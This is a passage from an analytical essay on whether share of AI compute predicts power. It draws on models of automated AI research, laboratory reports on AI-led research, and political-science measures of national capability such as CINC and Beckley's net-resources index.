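If the best researchers go to the laboratories with the most compute, compute share would reflect know-how as well as hardware, and would be a better proxy than its direct effect on models suggests. Epoch AI thinks the laboratories with the most compute probably also have the best people. These laboratories can pay more and often hire from others. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. *The Weakest Link*, by the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists access to advanced computing among the things that draw researchers to the United States.

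Researchers might concentrate at the companies with the most chips, because a company with more compute can justify a much higher offer for the same person. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for the most sought-after people during the 2025 recruitment contest. That would buy 5,000 chips at about $20,000 each, the price implied by Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's fleet. A researcher who made a fleet of a million chips 0.5% more productive would add the equivalent of 5,000 chips, which would match the bonus. In a laboratory with 20,000 chips, the same improvement would be worth 100 chips, or $2 million.

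Meta's recovery in 2026 fits this reasoning. But if the researchers it had recruited the year before caused much of that recovery, its compute took a long time to attract the necessary talent, and until then its share of compute was a misleading proxy for its power.

DeepSeek seems to be a counterexample, since it assembled a strong team with far fewer chips than the leading American AI companies. In April 2025, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, reported that only 24% of DeepSeek's researchers had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

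A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covered 356 researchers named on seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people had worked on all seven papers, which suggests that the company has kept much of its tacit knowledge.

The update also found that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that a longer stay in the United States didn't predict whether they remained there. This doesn't show that Chinese researchers usually go home, because the sample contains only people who contributed to a Chinese company's papers and so leaves out nearly everyone who went to America and joined an American laboratory. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. China may lose most of the researchers who go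 to the United States and still train enough at home to staff several good laboratories.

The regression offers only limited support for the idea that more compute brings more efficient research. All the major developers appear more efficient than small ones, though not all of these differences are statistically significant. Among the major developers, those with larger models look much less efficient, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no relation.

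If compute attracts talent, raw compute share would rank developers correctly but understate the gaps between them. Suppose one developer has three times its rival's compute, and this attracts researchers who make it 1.5 times as efficient as its rival at using compute. It would then have 4.5 times its rival's effective compute.

Share of compute would also stop tracking know-how when chips move for reasons unrelated to research. A country that hosts data centres for foreign companies gains compute within its borders but may gain few researchers. A government that seized a laboratory's data centres would control the chips at once, but it would have the know-how only if enough staff kept working for it. Britain's bomb project suggests that a few willing experts might not be enough, because each would know only part of the work.

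## What changes when AI systems do the research

A government that seized a laboratory's chips might not need the laboratory's staff if AI systems could do the research. The leading developers are trying to build such systems, and predictions conflict on whether their success would make compute share a better or worse proxy for power.

Compute share could become a better proxy for power if AI systems do the research. Today a developer with plenty of chips still has to recruit people who know how to use them. If AI systems did that work, the developer could get more of it by assigning more chips. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI does all the work of improving itself and only compute limits the pace. Compute share would then reflect much of the know-how it now misses.

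A small lead in methods could also compound. A developer with slightly better AI would find better methods sooner, use them to build better AI researchers, and extend its lead without increasing its share of chips. Amodei has argued that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), give a 60% chance that once AI does the research, better software alone will compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Keeping methods secret would also give a developer a larger advantage. If research moved three times as fast, a rival that took three months to learn a new method would fall behind by as much progress as previously took nine months.

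### Whether labour can replace compute

Both predictions depend on how much AI research needs experiments. Researchers usually have to try an idea on real chips to see whether it works, so a million AI researchers could end up waiting for the same few clusters. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

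Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard production function, a formula for how much a set of inputs yields:

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is effective research effort, $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is research labour by people or AI, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. Research effort is a kind of average of compute and labour, and $\sigma$ determines how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

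Suppose $K$ and $L$ both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then multiplies labour by 100. If the inputs are perfect substitutes (σ is infinite), $F$ is their ordinary average and rises to 50.5. If they are perfect complements (σ = 0), $F$ equals the smaller of the two and stays at 1, because there are no extra chips to test the extra ideas on. At σ = 1, $F$ rises to 10. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers the developer adds.

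Once AI does all the research, compute also supplies the labour. A developer with three times its rival's chips could run three times as many experiments and AI researchers, so it would have three times the research effort whatever the elasticity σ is. But σ does matter when the rival has better methods. The table compares a developer that has three times the chips with one whose methods let each chip run ten times as many AI researchers.

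| σ | Research effort with 3× the chips | Research effort with 10× the AI researchers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Infinite | 3 | 5.5 |

If σ is low, compute share will be a good guide to who is doing the most effective research. If σ is 1 or more, a developer with few chips could do more effective research than one with many.

### Attempts to estimate the elasticity

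Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For a firm that minimises its costs,

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ their wage and $r$ the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the laboratories shifted heavily towards it. The estimate is 2.58, which would make the two inputs easy to substitute.

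They then allowed for the growing size of the experiments that researchers need. They replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of a leading training run that a laboratory can afford. Training runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. The estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same four laboratories could be close to either extreme, depending on whether good research needs large experiments.

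The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption puts training compute on both sides of the equation for large experiments, so the estimate mostly reflects how staff numbers moved with prices. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that experiments and other research used up to nine times as much compute as final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant for ten years, but nobody has shown that it did. Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote a paper that calls their findings inconclusive.

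Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how fast research could go with unlimited AI labour and no new chips. The limit depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two have equal weight in the production function, the maximum is 2 times today's speed at σ = 0.5, about 6 times at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83 and 1,024 times at 0.91. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that compute would soon stop any software intelligence explosion. Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87.

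Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to AI. Economists usually observe a ratio of labour to capital that varies about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, whereas hiring more workers doesn't make a factory's machines more efficient. The world has enough compute for fewer experiments at the scale of leading training runs than it did ten years ago, because those runs have grown faster than the total stock of compute. Yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero.

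Forethought settles on a range of 0.83 to 1 for σ, based largely on an intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is implausible and one below about 30-fold is somewhat implausible. It thinks the choice within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with only 1,000 times the labour, its formula already gives research about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1.

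The maximum also depends on giving the inputs equal weights. If compute is already the scarcer input and has 80% of the weight, the maximum at σ = 0.83 drops from 32 to 3. If compute has 20% of the weight, the maximum rises to about 3,100. Forethought gives a suitably wide forecast, a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### Whether a lead in methods would compound

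Even without a shortage of chips, AI research could slow down because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{effort from capability}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{capability from efficiency}} > 1$$

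The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they take efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year. On Epoch AI's data, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) requires about 15% more effective compute. With a return of 1, each one-point rise would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15% for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself.

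In an Anthropic survey, staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to nothing in early 2025, and the company's models had gained 16 ECI points since then, so reported productivity rose about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

Their threshold is less certain than the conclusion. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still triples, each point would need to add only about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But that 9% assumes a fourfold speed-up in labour, which is probably far too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55-fold, or less than 3% a point. Even a twofold speed-up would add only about 4%.

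The same condition decides whether a lead in methods widens. Suppose two developers have equal, fixed compute, neither learns from the other, and one has methods that are 10% more efficient. Let efficiency $A$ improve at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^E$$

where $E$ combines the help that AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If $E$ is 1.5 and the rival's efficiency is initially growing at a threefold yearly rate, the lead grows from 10% to 24% in a year and 85% in eighteen months. If $E$ is 0.5, it shrinks to about 6% in a year, because the leader reaches the harder problems first. On the estimates of Cunningham and colleagues, $E$ is currently below 1, so a lead in methods alone should shrink.

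A leader needn't keep its compute fixed, of course. It could earn more from its better models and buy more chips, in which case its compute share would eventually rise as well. It might have to do so if new methods work only in very large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. With $T$ at 10, raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. A developer with twice the compute and the same methods would reach 400.

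People could also remain the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes two ways in which better AI helps research. More efficient AI lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while more capable AI shrinks the set of tasks that only people can do. The paper models these tasks as complements, so even a large amount of AI labour adds little while people still have to do an essential part of the work. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it doesn't show which bottleneck would come first. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. As long as essential tasks still require people, a developer can't get all the talent it needs by buying compute.

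### What the laboratories report

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based this estimate on Slack messages and other work records, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely on its own.

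Anthropic's own models did the rating, and they might overrate work that resembles their own or miss decisions that staff made in conversation and never wrote down. A 26% share of the work is also not the same as a 26% increase in speed, since the remaining tasks may limit the overall speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, which is well below the fourfold gain in the staff survey.

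METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic's February case on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Without comparable figures from rivals, an analyst can't tell whether Anthropic's 26% puts it ahead.

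OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day worked by a person in its research organisation. This figure measures how long the agents run, so an agent that spends all day on a dead end adds as much as one that solves the problem. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

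Some of OpenAI's figures suggest that compute is starting to provide research labour. The heaviest 10% of AI users in its research organisation each consume more than $7,000 of AI work a day at customer prices, while an early-career researcher on $350,000 a year earns about $1,500 per working day. A laboratory with few chips would struggle to match that level of use, even if its models were equally good.

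OpenAI also calls compute a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Growth in training experiments on other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers apparently had other experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if compute was limiting their progress.

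*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do research without direction. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were each given the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the researchers rejected both. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

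The agents proposed sensible ideas but tested them on small or artificial datasets, then treated the weak results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing course. They spent less than half of their budget for AI use, so a larger budget would probably not have fixed the papers. On these two questions, compute could provide the engineering but not yet the judgement of a good researcher.

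Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

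## How well counts of resources have predicted outcomes between states

Evidence on how compute affects AI research goes back only a few years, but political scientists have about two centuries of wars and disputes in which to study the wider question of whether the side with more resources gets its way. They have tested measures built much like compute share on this record, and the standard one has predicted outcomes poorly.

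### The standard index

Most researchers who need a number for national power use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online course on conflict research, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The index is the average of a country's shares of the six world totals:

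$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is country $i$'s amount of component $k$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all countries. A score of 1 would mean that one country had all of every component. The table shows the index calculation for two invented countries, one rich and one populous.

| Share of world total | Rich country | Populous country |
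|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 25% | 5% |
| Military personnel | 6% | 20% |
| Iron and steel | 14% | 9% |
| Energy | 16% | 8% |
| Total population | 4% | 22% |
| Urban population | 7% | 14% |
| CINC (average) | 12% | 13% |

On the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), a populous country can score slightly higher than a rich one that spends five times as much on its armed forces. People in cities count twice because the index includes both total and urban population. Steel production counts as much as military spending, which made more sense in 1914 than it does now. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone adds over eight percentage points to its score. China has outranked the United States on CINC since the mid-1990s, when the American economy was still several times as large.

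Compute share is calculated like one of CINC's six components, with AI chips in place of steel. It avoids the need to weight unlike things but shares CINC's other weaknesses. It counts everything an actor holds, including what is committed elsewhere, and it doesn't account for the opponent or the issue, which was Baldwin's complaint about such measures.

### Gross and net resources

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross indicators such as population and GDP are misleading because they count a country's assets but not its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but the country also has to feed, police and defend it. What a country can use against a rival is whatever remains after these costs. Reliable accounts of such costs don't exist for most countries and periods, so Beckley uses a simple substitute:

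$$\text{GDP} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}} = \frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

GDP measures the size of a country's economy, and GDP per head roughly indicates how much it has to spare. The choice of measure matters a great deal for China. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's later book, the International Monetary Fund announced in 2014 that China's GDP, adjusted for prices, had passed America's. If the two GDPs were equal, the countries' scores under Beckley's formula would differ only because of population. China had more than four times as many people, so the United States would have scored more than four times as high.

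One of Beckley's main cases is the rivalry between China and Britain in the nineteenth century. China had a larger economy for much of that time but suffered repeated defeats. The next table applies his formula to the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which are in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences. The last row uses surplus domestic product, another measure that *The Balance of Power and War* describes. It is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive, which is assumed to be $400 a head.

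| | China, 1850 | Britain, 1850 | China, 1870 | Britain, 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (billions) | $247 | $63 | $190 | $100 |
| GDP per head | $600 | $2,330 | $530 | $3,190 |
| Beckley's measure (China in 1850 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 68 | 216 |
| Surplus (billions) | $82 | $52 | $47 | $88 |

By 1870 China still had almost twice Britain's GDP, but Britain was about three times as strong on Beckley's measure and had nearly twice the surplus. Part of the change came from a civil war in China that killed tens of millions of people. Large countries often have to use some of their resources to hold themselves together, and a count of total resources leaves this out.

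The 1850 figures fit the theory less well. Britain had won the First Opium War in 1842, but in these estimates the two countries were level in 1850 on Beckley's measure, and China was well ahead on surplus. Britain won with a small, specialised force that had steam-powered gunboats and better guns, while most of China's wealth was of no use on the coast, where the war was decided. Net resources are therefore a better guide than gross resources to the course of this rivalry over several decades, but not to its first war.

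Beckley's other long rivalries are Japan against China, Germany against Russia, and the United States against the Soviet Union. In each, the country with more net resources did better than the one ahead on gross measures. He chose rivalries in which the two kinds of measure disagreed, which is a good way to decide between them, but a handful of chosen cases can't show how often either is right. So he also compared the measures across large datasets of disputes and wars. His measure predicted the winner more often than GDP or CINC did, though it was still wrong in many cases.

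### Prediction against a baseline

A measure can predict most winners correctly and still be a poor predictor of outcomes. Suppose that 80 of 100 disputes end in stalemate, the side with more resources wins 14, and the other side wins 6. The side with more resources wins 70% of the disputes that have a winner. But across all 100 disputes, always forecasting a win for that side would be right only 14 times, while always forecasting stalemate would be right 80 times. Stalemate is the most common result of disputes between states, so a useful measure has to predict results more accurately than a constant forecast of stalemate.

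Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, ran this kind of test on the capability ratio, the usual way of comparing two countries with CINC:

$$\text{capability ratio} = \frac{\text{CINC}_A}{\text{CINC}_A + \text{CINC}_B}$$

The ratio for the rich and populous countries in the first table is 12/25, or 0.48. Carroll and Kenkel found that the ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes ended.

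They then used the same data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. They gave the six components for both countries as separate inputs to a group of machine-learning models, which learned from past disputes how the components related to the result. The combined model estimates how likely each side would be to win a dispute between the two countries. It can learn, for example, that extra soldiers matter little when the other side has far more money, or that steel matters only in combination with something else. The original measure can't represent either pattern because it averages the components with fixed weights.

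The DOE score was an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio at predicting outcomes. That doesn't mean it was right ten times as often, which would be impossible if guessing "stalemate" is already right most of the time. The comparison concerns how much each measure improves on guessing:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\text{error of the guess} - \text{error of the measure}}{\text{error of the guess}}$$

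If the capability ratio removed 1% of the error, a measure ten times as good would remove 10%. Even the better measure therefore left most of what decides a dispute unexplained.

The choice of measure can also change what researchers conclude. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study of when states fight, replacing the standard measure of power with the DOE score. Contrary to the original, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement had far more power. Making the same replacement in 18 other studies that included power as a control usually improved the fit, both to the data used for estimation and to data held back.

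*The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice of measure as less important, because the various measures of national power are strongly correlated. Much of that correlation comes from easy comparisons across nearly two hundred countries, such as the United States and Luxembourg, which every measure ranks the same way. The measures can still differ over pairs like China and the United States, which are the ones people argue about. Compute share will likewise agree with almost any other index of AI power across the whole world, since most countries have hardly any AI chips. This agreement would be little evidence that compute share ranks the leading companies correctly.

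Resources are even worse at predicting which disputes begin. The same chapter models the start of military confrontations between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. A country with ten times the CINC score of another had about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation with it in a given year, while being neighbours by land or sea multiplied the odds by about 23. When the analysis ignored which side started the confrontation, unequal pairs were instead less likely than equal ones to have one. In both versions, the balance of power made a negligible difference to the chance of conflict.

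These tests probably understate how much resources matter, because they cover only disputes that happened. A weak country that expects to lose often gives way before any soldiers move, so the data leave it out. The disputes that remain involve countries that were more evenly matched than they looked, or that cared unusually strongly about the issue. Studying only open disputes might similarly miss much of the influence of a large stock of chips, if competitors and officials avoided fights with its owner.

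### Control over resources, actors or outcomes

Another response to these failures is to stop inferring power from resources. Hart (1976), in *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations*, distinguishes measures of control over resources, over other actors, and over events and outcomes. CINC and compute share both measure the first. Dahl's definition of power concerns the second.

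Analysts sometimes infer that an actor can be controlled by a trading partner it depends on, but Hart gives several examples where this inference fails. When Britain put economic pressure on Iceland in 1953, Iceland shifted its trade to the Soviet Union. Cuba did the same under American pressure in 1959–60. Rhodesia lost much of its trade to sanctions between 1966 and 1968 but still refused to give its black citizens equal treatment. Customers threatened by a cloud company could likewise switch providers or accept the loss.

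Hart prefers to measure control over outcomes because many outcomes depend on several actors together. No single member of OPEC could afford to raise the price of oil alone in the 1970s, since buyers would have gone to cheaper exporters, but the members could raise it together. To turn this into numbers, he uses a model by the sociologist James Coleman, in which actors are powerful if they control events that other powerful actors care about:

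$$r_i = \sum_k c_{ik} v_k, \qquad v_k = \sum_i x_{ik} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is actor $i$'s power, $c_{ik}$ is its share of control over event $k$, $x_{ik}$ is the share of its interest that it gives to that event, and $v_k$ is the event's value. The actors' powers add up to 1.

Suppose a cloud company alone decides whether a developer gets chips, and the developer alone decides whether the cloud company may sell its model. The cloud company gives 80% of its interest to the model and 20% to the chips. The developer gives 60% to the model and only 40% to the chips, because it has another supplier. Solving the equations gives the cloud company a third of the power. If the other supplier closes and the developer's interest in the chips rises to 80%, the cloud company's power rises to a half, even though it has the same number of chips.

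Coleman's model needs figures for control and interest, and these have to come from somebody's judgement. Hart suggests asking several judges and giving them feedback to reduce errors.

Measuring outcomes has other problems. Outcomes are known only afterwards, so they can't serve as a warning. They also have many causes. If a government cuts a regulation that an AI company disliked, the company may have caused the change, or the government may have wanted it anyway. *The Balance of Power and War* points out that identifying power in Dahl's sense requires knowing what the other side would have done without interference, which is almost impossible to observe between countries. Explanations can also become circular, because a country's power can't explain why it won if winning is the only evidence that it was powerful.

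Carroll and Kenkel partly avoid these problems by combining the two approaches. They use the outcomes of past disputes to learn which resources matter, then use resources to forecast the results of disputes that haven't happened. Other people can check these forecasts. But the method can't establish that resources caused the outcomes, because countries with more resources may also have had good governments or strong allies that caused them instead.

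### What carries over to compute

Beckley's argument suggests subtracting the chips an actor can't spare before comparing it with its rivals:

$$C_{\text{free}} = C_{\text{running}} - C_{\text{committed}} - C_{\text{upkeep}}$$

Committed compute is what the actor owes to others under contract. Upkeep is the compute it must use to keep itself going, such as by serving the customers whose payments cover its electricity bill. Suppose one company runs 2 million H100e, with 1.3 million under contract and 300,000 used for upkeep, which leaves 400,000 to spare. Another runs 1 million, with 200,000 under contract and 200,000 used for upkeep, which leaves 600,000. The second company has half as much compute in total but 1.5 times as much available for new uses.

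Which compute to subtract depends on the kind of power being measured. Compute that serves customers isn't available for research, but it is the source of any influence a company gains from many people depending on its AI. A government could also free up contracted chips in an emergency, so an analyst would need at least two figures, one for ordinary conditions and one for a crisis.

Beckley's formula itself shouldn't be applied to compute. If a country's score were its compute multiplied by its compute per head, the score would double if half its people left and its compute stayed the same. GDP per head is a rough sign of what a country can spare because people consume most of what an economy produces, but they don't need a fixed amount of compute to live.

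The tests by Carroll and Kenkel suggest judging compute share by whether it forecasts outcomes better than a simple guess. For a contest between an AI company and a regulator, that guess might be that nothing changes. The test would need to use cases that played no part in choosing the measure, preferably with the forecasts written down beforehand. The comparison of five American developers' compute with their ECI scores was a test of this kind, but it covered too few companies to settle much, and the outcome was model quality, which is only a resource. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that quantitative rankings of national power "can provide false confidence". Publishing a measure's record of past forecasts next to the ranking would help prevent that.

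AI researchers can't yet do what Carroll and Kenkel did, because a flexible model needs many past contests to learn from. With a dozen cases, it would find patterns that were only coincidences. For now, a simple measure with known weaknesses is probably safer than a complicated one fitted to a few famous events.

The historical record also gives some reason to expect compute share to predict the outcomes of long contests of production better than those of single confrontations. Over decades, the side with more resources can replace its losses and try again after mistakes, and luck matters less. A single dispute may depend on geography, allies, or how much each side cares. By this reasoning, a large advantage in compute should help a country produce more AI services over several years, but it should be a much weaker predictor of whether that country will win one dispute over a trade rule next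 month. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Beckley's rivalries and Carroll and Kenkel's disputes differ in more than length.

This evidence is hard to apply to AI because shares of compute change much faster than a country's wealth or population. China was still poor and populous twenty years after the First Opium War, whereas an actor that stopped buying chips today would lose about two thirds of its share of compute within a year. Current share is therefore a weak predictor of who would win a long contest, where resources should matter most. The ability to keep buying chips, which depends on money, electricity and access to suppliers, may be a better predictor.

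### Where the comparison fails

Compute is easier to transfer than any of the resources in CINC. SpaceX rented Anthropic an entire data centre within weeks, while a country can't rent another country's population. A measure of national resources at the start of a war roughly describes what each side will fight with in the first months, but a measure of compute at the start of a contest may soon be out of date if one side has cash and a willing supplier.

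Companies hold much of the world's compute, and their disputes differ from those between states. States have their own armies and no higher authority to appeal to. An AI company operates under the laws of a government that could tax it, regulate it or take its data centres, so it could have more chips than its government and still lose a dispute with it. It might also win by means that hardly appear in data on wars, such as lobbying or moving its business abroad. The capability ratio's poor record is a reason to demand evidence that compute share is a valid proxy for power, but it doesn't show that compute share will predict outcomes equally badly.

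Compute is probably also easier to switch between uses than steel or soldiers. The old measures may have failed partly because resources suited to one contest were useless in another, which would be less of a problem for compute. That possibility cannot be tested with the record of two centuries of disputes.

Research on civil wars is closer to the problem of a faction inside a country. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2023) used machine learning on civil conflicts in Africa and the Middle East to estimate the military power of ethnic groups from their characteristics. It found that the imbalance between a group's political and military power was crucial to how likely the group was to fight. Neither kind of power alone was enough to identify the dangerous cases. If something similar holds for AI, a faction with a large share of compute and little say in government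 could be a greater risk than one with the same share and a secure place in government. Ethnic groups with armed members are a distant comparison for an AI company or a ministry, though, so the same pattern may not appear.

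## What turns AI capability into power over people and institutions

Capable AI gives an actor more influence if the actor also has data that others can't get, access to customers and workplaces, organisations that can change how they work, or legal authority backed by force. Owning many chips doesn't guarantee any of these, and an actor can have all of them with few chips of its own. A faction with plenty of chips but little say in government still needs some way to make other people comply, as does a company with an excellent model.

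### Data that only some actors can get

A developer can rent chips from several suppliers but can get a police identity database only from the state. The same data can serve many users at once, so a firm that learns from police footage may be able to apply what it learned to products for shops and offices.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied what Chinese authorities and AI firms gained from facial recognition. Three of the same economists, Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, had found in a companion study that firms developed more commercial software when a contract gave them access to government data. The amount of data can be very large; in 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

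*AI-tocracy* examines whether the authorities gained too. It matches 9,267 episodes of local unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with the contracts that police and other security agencies gave to facial-recognition firms. Agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To check, the economists used local weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on what the police buy. Purchases also rose after unrest that the weather predicted.

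The economists then tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison between places, so the economists looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Such weather led to less unrest where security agencies had already built up more facial recognition. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police use of the technology.

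The firms also benefited. Two years after its first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting.

This is political control in Dahl's sense, since people who would have protested did not. It probably took very little compute. Suppose each of the 30 million people in the Heilongjiang system passed 20 cameras a day, and each identification took 50 billion operations, about half to turn the face into numbers and half to compare it with every stored face. The total would be $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day, less than a fifth of what one H100 can do in a day at its rated peak. Finding faces in continuous video takes much more compute, but even 10,000 H100s would have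 been less than 0.1% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They infer a political motive from the timing of a contract, and they count software products without measuring how good each one is. Their evidence also concerns a state that already had police, courts and control of the press. Facial recognition made that state's power more effective, and it would have done much less for a company that could identify protesters but not arrest them.

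### Access to customers and workplaces

A company can gain influence over people who depend on its products, even without police. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* calls this private governance, meaning that a firm's contracts and technical choices set terms that others can't easily negotiate. According to the paper, the danger is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them.

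The cost of switching suppliers roughly limits an AI supplier's influence over a customer. Suppose a hospital would have to spend $3 million to move its records, security checks and staff training to another supplier of equal quality. Its present supplier could impose new conditions costing the hospital up to $3 million before switching became worthwhile. If common technical standards cut the switching cost to $200,000, the supplier would lose most of its leverage even though it had as much compute as before. A choice of several models may not help the hospital, however, if they all run on the same company's cloud.

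AI suppliers can affect workers who never chose them. A few companies could determine how thousands of employers measure performance and use automated recommendations in hiring, scheduling and dismissal. The employer remains legally responsible, but it may be unable to inspect the system or explain a decision to the worker affected.

Useful AI doesn't automatically give its supplier this kind of hold. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals who used ChatGPT for short writing tasks took about 40% less time and did better work. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour. Both studies tested early models on particular tasks, so they don't show how much whole firms gained. The benefit might go to workers as higher pay, to customers as lower prices, or to the employer as profit.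 If an AI system saves a firm $1 million a year and competition keeps the system's price at $50,000 a year, the supplier gets only 5% of the benefit.

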